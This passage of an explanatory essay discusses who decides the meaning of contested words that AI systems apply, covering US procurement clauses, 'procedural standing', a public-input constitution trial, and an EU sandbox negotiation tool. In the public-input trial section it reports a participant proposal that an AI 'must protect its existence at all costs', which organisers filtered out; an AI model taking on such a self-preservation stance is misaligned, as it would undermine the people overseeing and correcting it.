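The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, drafted a contract clause to put the principles into effect. The Business Software Alliance, which represents companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that the draft relied on vague standards and would be hard to implement, according to 商傳媒. He and colleagues make much the same complaint about AI companies' own principles. The agency issued its AI clause around the beginning of October. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that some people who had commented on the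 draft were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice. Later that month, the Pentagon issued guidance for its own AI purchases, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

### Power over the categories

Mushkani is less interested in who has the right definition than in who can change it. He uses the term "procedural standing" for the ability of affected people to influence, contest, revise or appeal decisions about a system. If Dana can only appeal the verdict on one post, she has power over an output. With full standing, she could also challenge the politics group's rule that a message isn't harassment until she has asked the sender to stop. Hewitt's due process also relied on debate between rival accounts, but Mushkani is more specific about the powers people need:

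- *Consultation* lets people speak.
- *Co-design* gives them influence over the categories.
- *Delegated authority* lets them make certain decisions themselves.
- *A veto or pause* lets them stop a release under agreed conditions.
- *An appeal* obliges a named person to respond to their objection.
- *Binding review* stops a decision from going ahead until the review is complete.

A company could call any of these participation, but letting people speak at a workshop or publishing a list of labels doesn't show that anyone outside the company could change the labels.

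These procedures take money and patience. Mushkani thinks organisers should pay participants, translate materials, make meetings accessible and reply to objections, and he warns that people get tired of being consulted. If the platform paid ten members of each of the two groups $30 an hour to attend three two-hour meetings about "harassment", it would spend $3,600 on one word, before paying staff or translators. Fifty words would cost $180,000, and anyone who attended every meeting would spend 300 hours in them. A platform could afford this for a few important words but hardly for its whole vocabulary.

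Researchers have mostly tried the weaker forms. Participants in the Montreal project helped choose the criteria for public spaces. In another of Mushkani's projects, 12 people rated 60 places on 20 streets for inclusivity, and researchers then applied a model trained on those ratings to about 45,000 street images. Participants linked inclusivity to acceptance, safety and belonging, but the model could shift the word's meaning towards how a street looks. It is partly or wholly unclear whether participants in these projects and a third one kept any power over how others published, revised or used the results. Mushkani proposes an audit to record who has which powers, but nobody has shown that it leads to better decisions.

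A larger trial, which He and colleagues describe, gave members of the public a role closer to co-design than to a veto by letting them propose principles for an AI model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 American adults, who submitted over 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organisers kept statements that had enough support within the different opinion groups and turned them into training principles.

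The trial also showed how much the organisers still have to decide. One participant proposed that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another that developers should not train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Someone also suggested that an AI "must protect its existence at all costs". The developers filtered out some proposals, but He and colleagues think such projects need better ways to tell proposals made in bad faith from unpopular minority opinions.

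Procedural standing doesn't solve the problem of powerful members either. If the religious community held a meeting about the meaning of "abuse", the elders might run it, and the woman might not dare to speak in front of her husband. She would need a way to object in private, and someone the elders don't control would have to respond.

### A tool for negotiating meanings

A European design for a software tool gives a more concrete idea of how people might negotiate a meaning. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, where a company can develop and test an AI system under a national authority's supervision. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2026) describes a tool for the company, the technical experts who test its system, and the regulator to use in these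 sandboxes. The design builds on Lee's work on boundary negotiating artifacts.

They begin by describing the system, including its purpose and intended users. Next they choose tests and checklists from a catalog, run them, and discuss the results on a shared dashboard. The software logs the changes they make and generates a report for the regulator to evaluate. They need to discuss the results because the same result can be good or bad depending on the use. An object detector that is 99% accurate may be fine for a security camera but unacceptable for a self-driving car that has to avoid pedestrians.

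The hospital's assistant might go through the same process. Suppose its developer reports that it identifies "recovered" patients with 99% accuracy. A technical expert could point out on the dashboard that surgeons supplied all the reference answers, and the regulator could ask for another test based on physiotherapists' judgments. They would then discover the disagreement between surgeons and physiotherapists before the assistant affected any patients, and the log would record what they did about it.

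Nobody has tested the tool in a working sandbox. Landa-Oregi and colleagues showed three versions to people at technology events and a workshop. Ten people discussed the initial concept, and only the technical users really understood it. About 100 people saw the next version and 70 saw the last one, which the researchers say was well received. Their evidence comes from discussions and their own notes, and confidentiality agreements prevent them from publishing quotations. People may also praise a demonstration and never use the product, as Star found when she visited the nematode laboratories.

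The design also gives no role to the people an AI system affects. The developer, the expert and the regulator could agree on a meaning of "recovered" without asking a single patient or physiotherapist. Adding them to the dashboard would be easy and would let them comment, but giving them a veto would require the regulator to accept limits on its authority.

### Three separate decisions

These proposals differ in what they settle:

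| Proposal | What does the word mean? | Who may change it? | Can users see the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter principles | One closely worded reading | The developer | Only if the developer publishes the principles |
| Ordinary meaning | Whatever people normally mean | In Anthropic's case, the company | Not necessarily in the answer itself |
| Local norms | It varies by community | Whoever sets the community's norms, within outside limits | Only if the community or the system explains it |
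| US neutrality requirement | "Neutral", without a definition | The government | Yes, if the model relies on the exception for visible judgments |
| Procedural standing | Whatever the procedure produces | Affected people, as far as their powers allow | Yes, if the reasons and dissent are public |
| Sandbox tool | Whatever the parties work out | The parties, under the regulator's supervision | The parties can, but users may not |

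Settling one of these questions leaves the others open. The hospital could adopt a strict definition of "recovered" and still let physiotherapists reopen it every year. It could also leave the word undefined but let the insurer decide every disputed case. The meaning would then be flexible, but the authority to interpret it would not be. People who argue for flexibility often overlook this second possibility.

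Disclosing which definition was used is usually the easiest part, because it doesn't require people to agree on one. The counselling assistant could tell the woman that it applied the elders' definition of "abuse" and that other definitions exist. She would need to know this to exercise any right to challenge the definition. Even without such a right, she could take her question to someone else.
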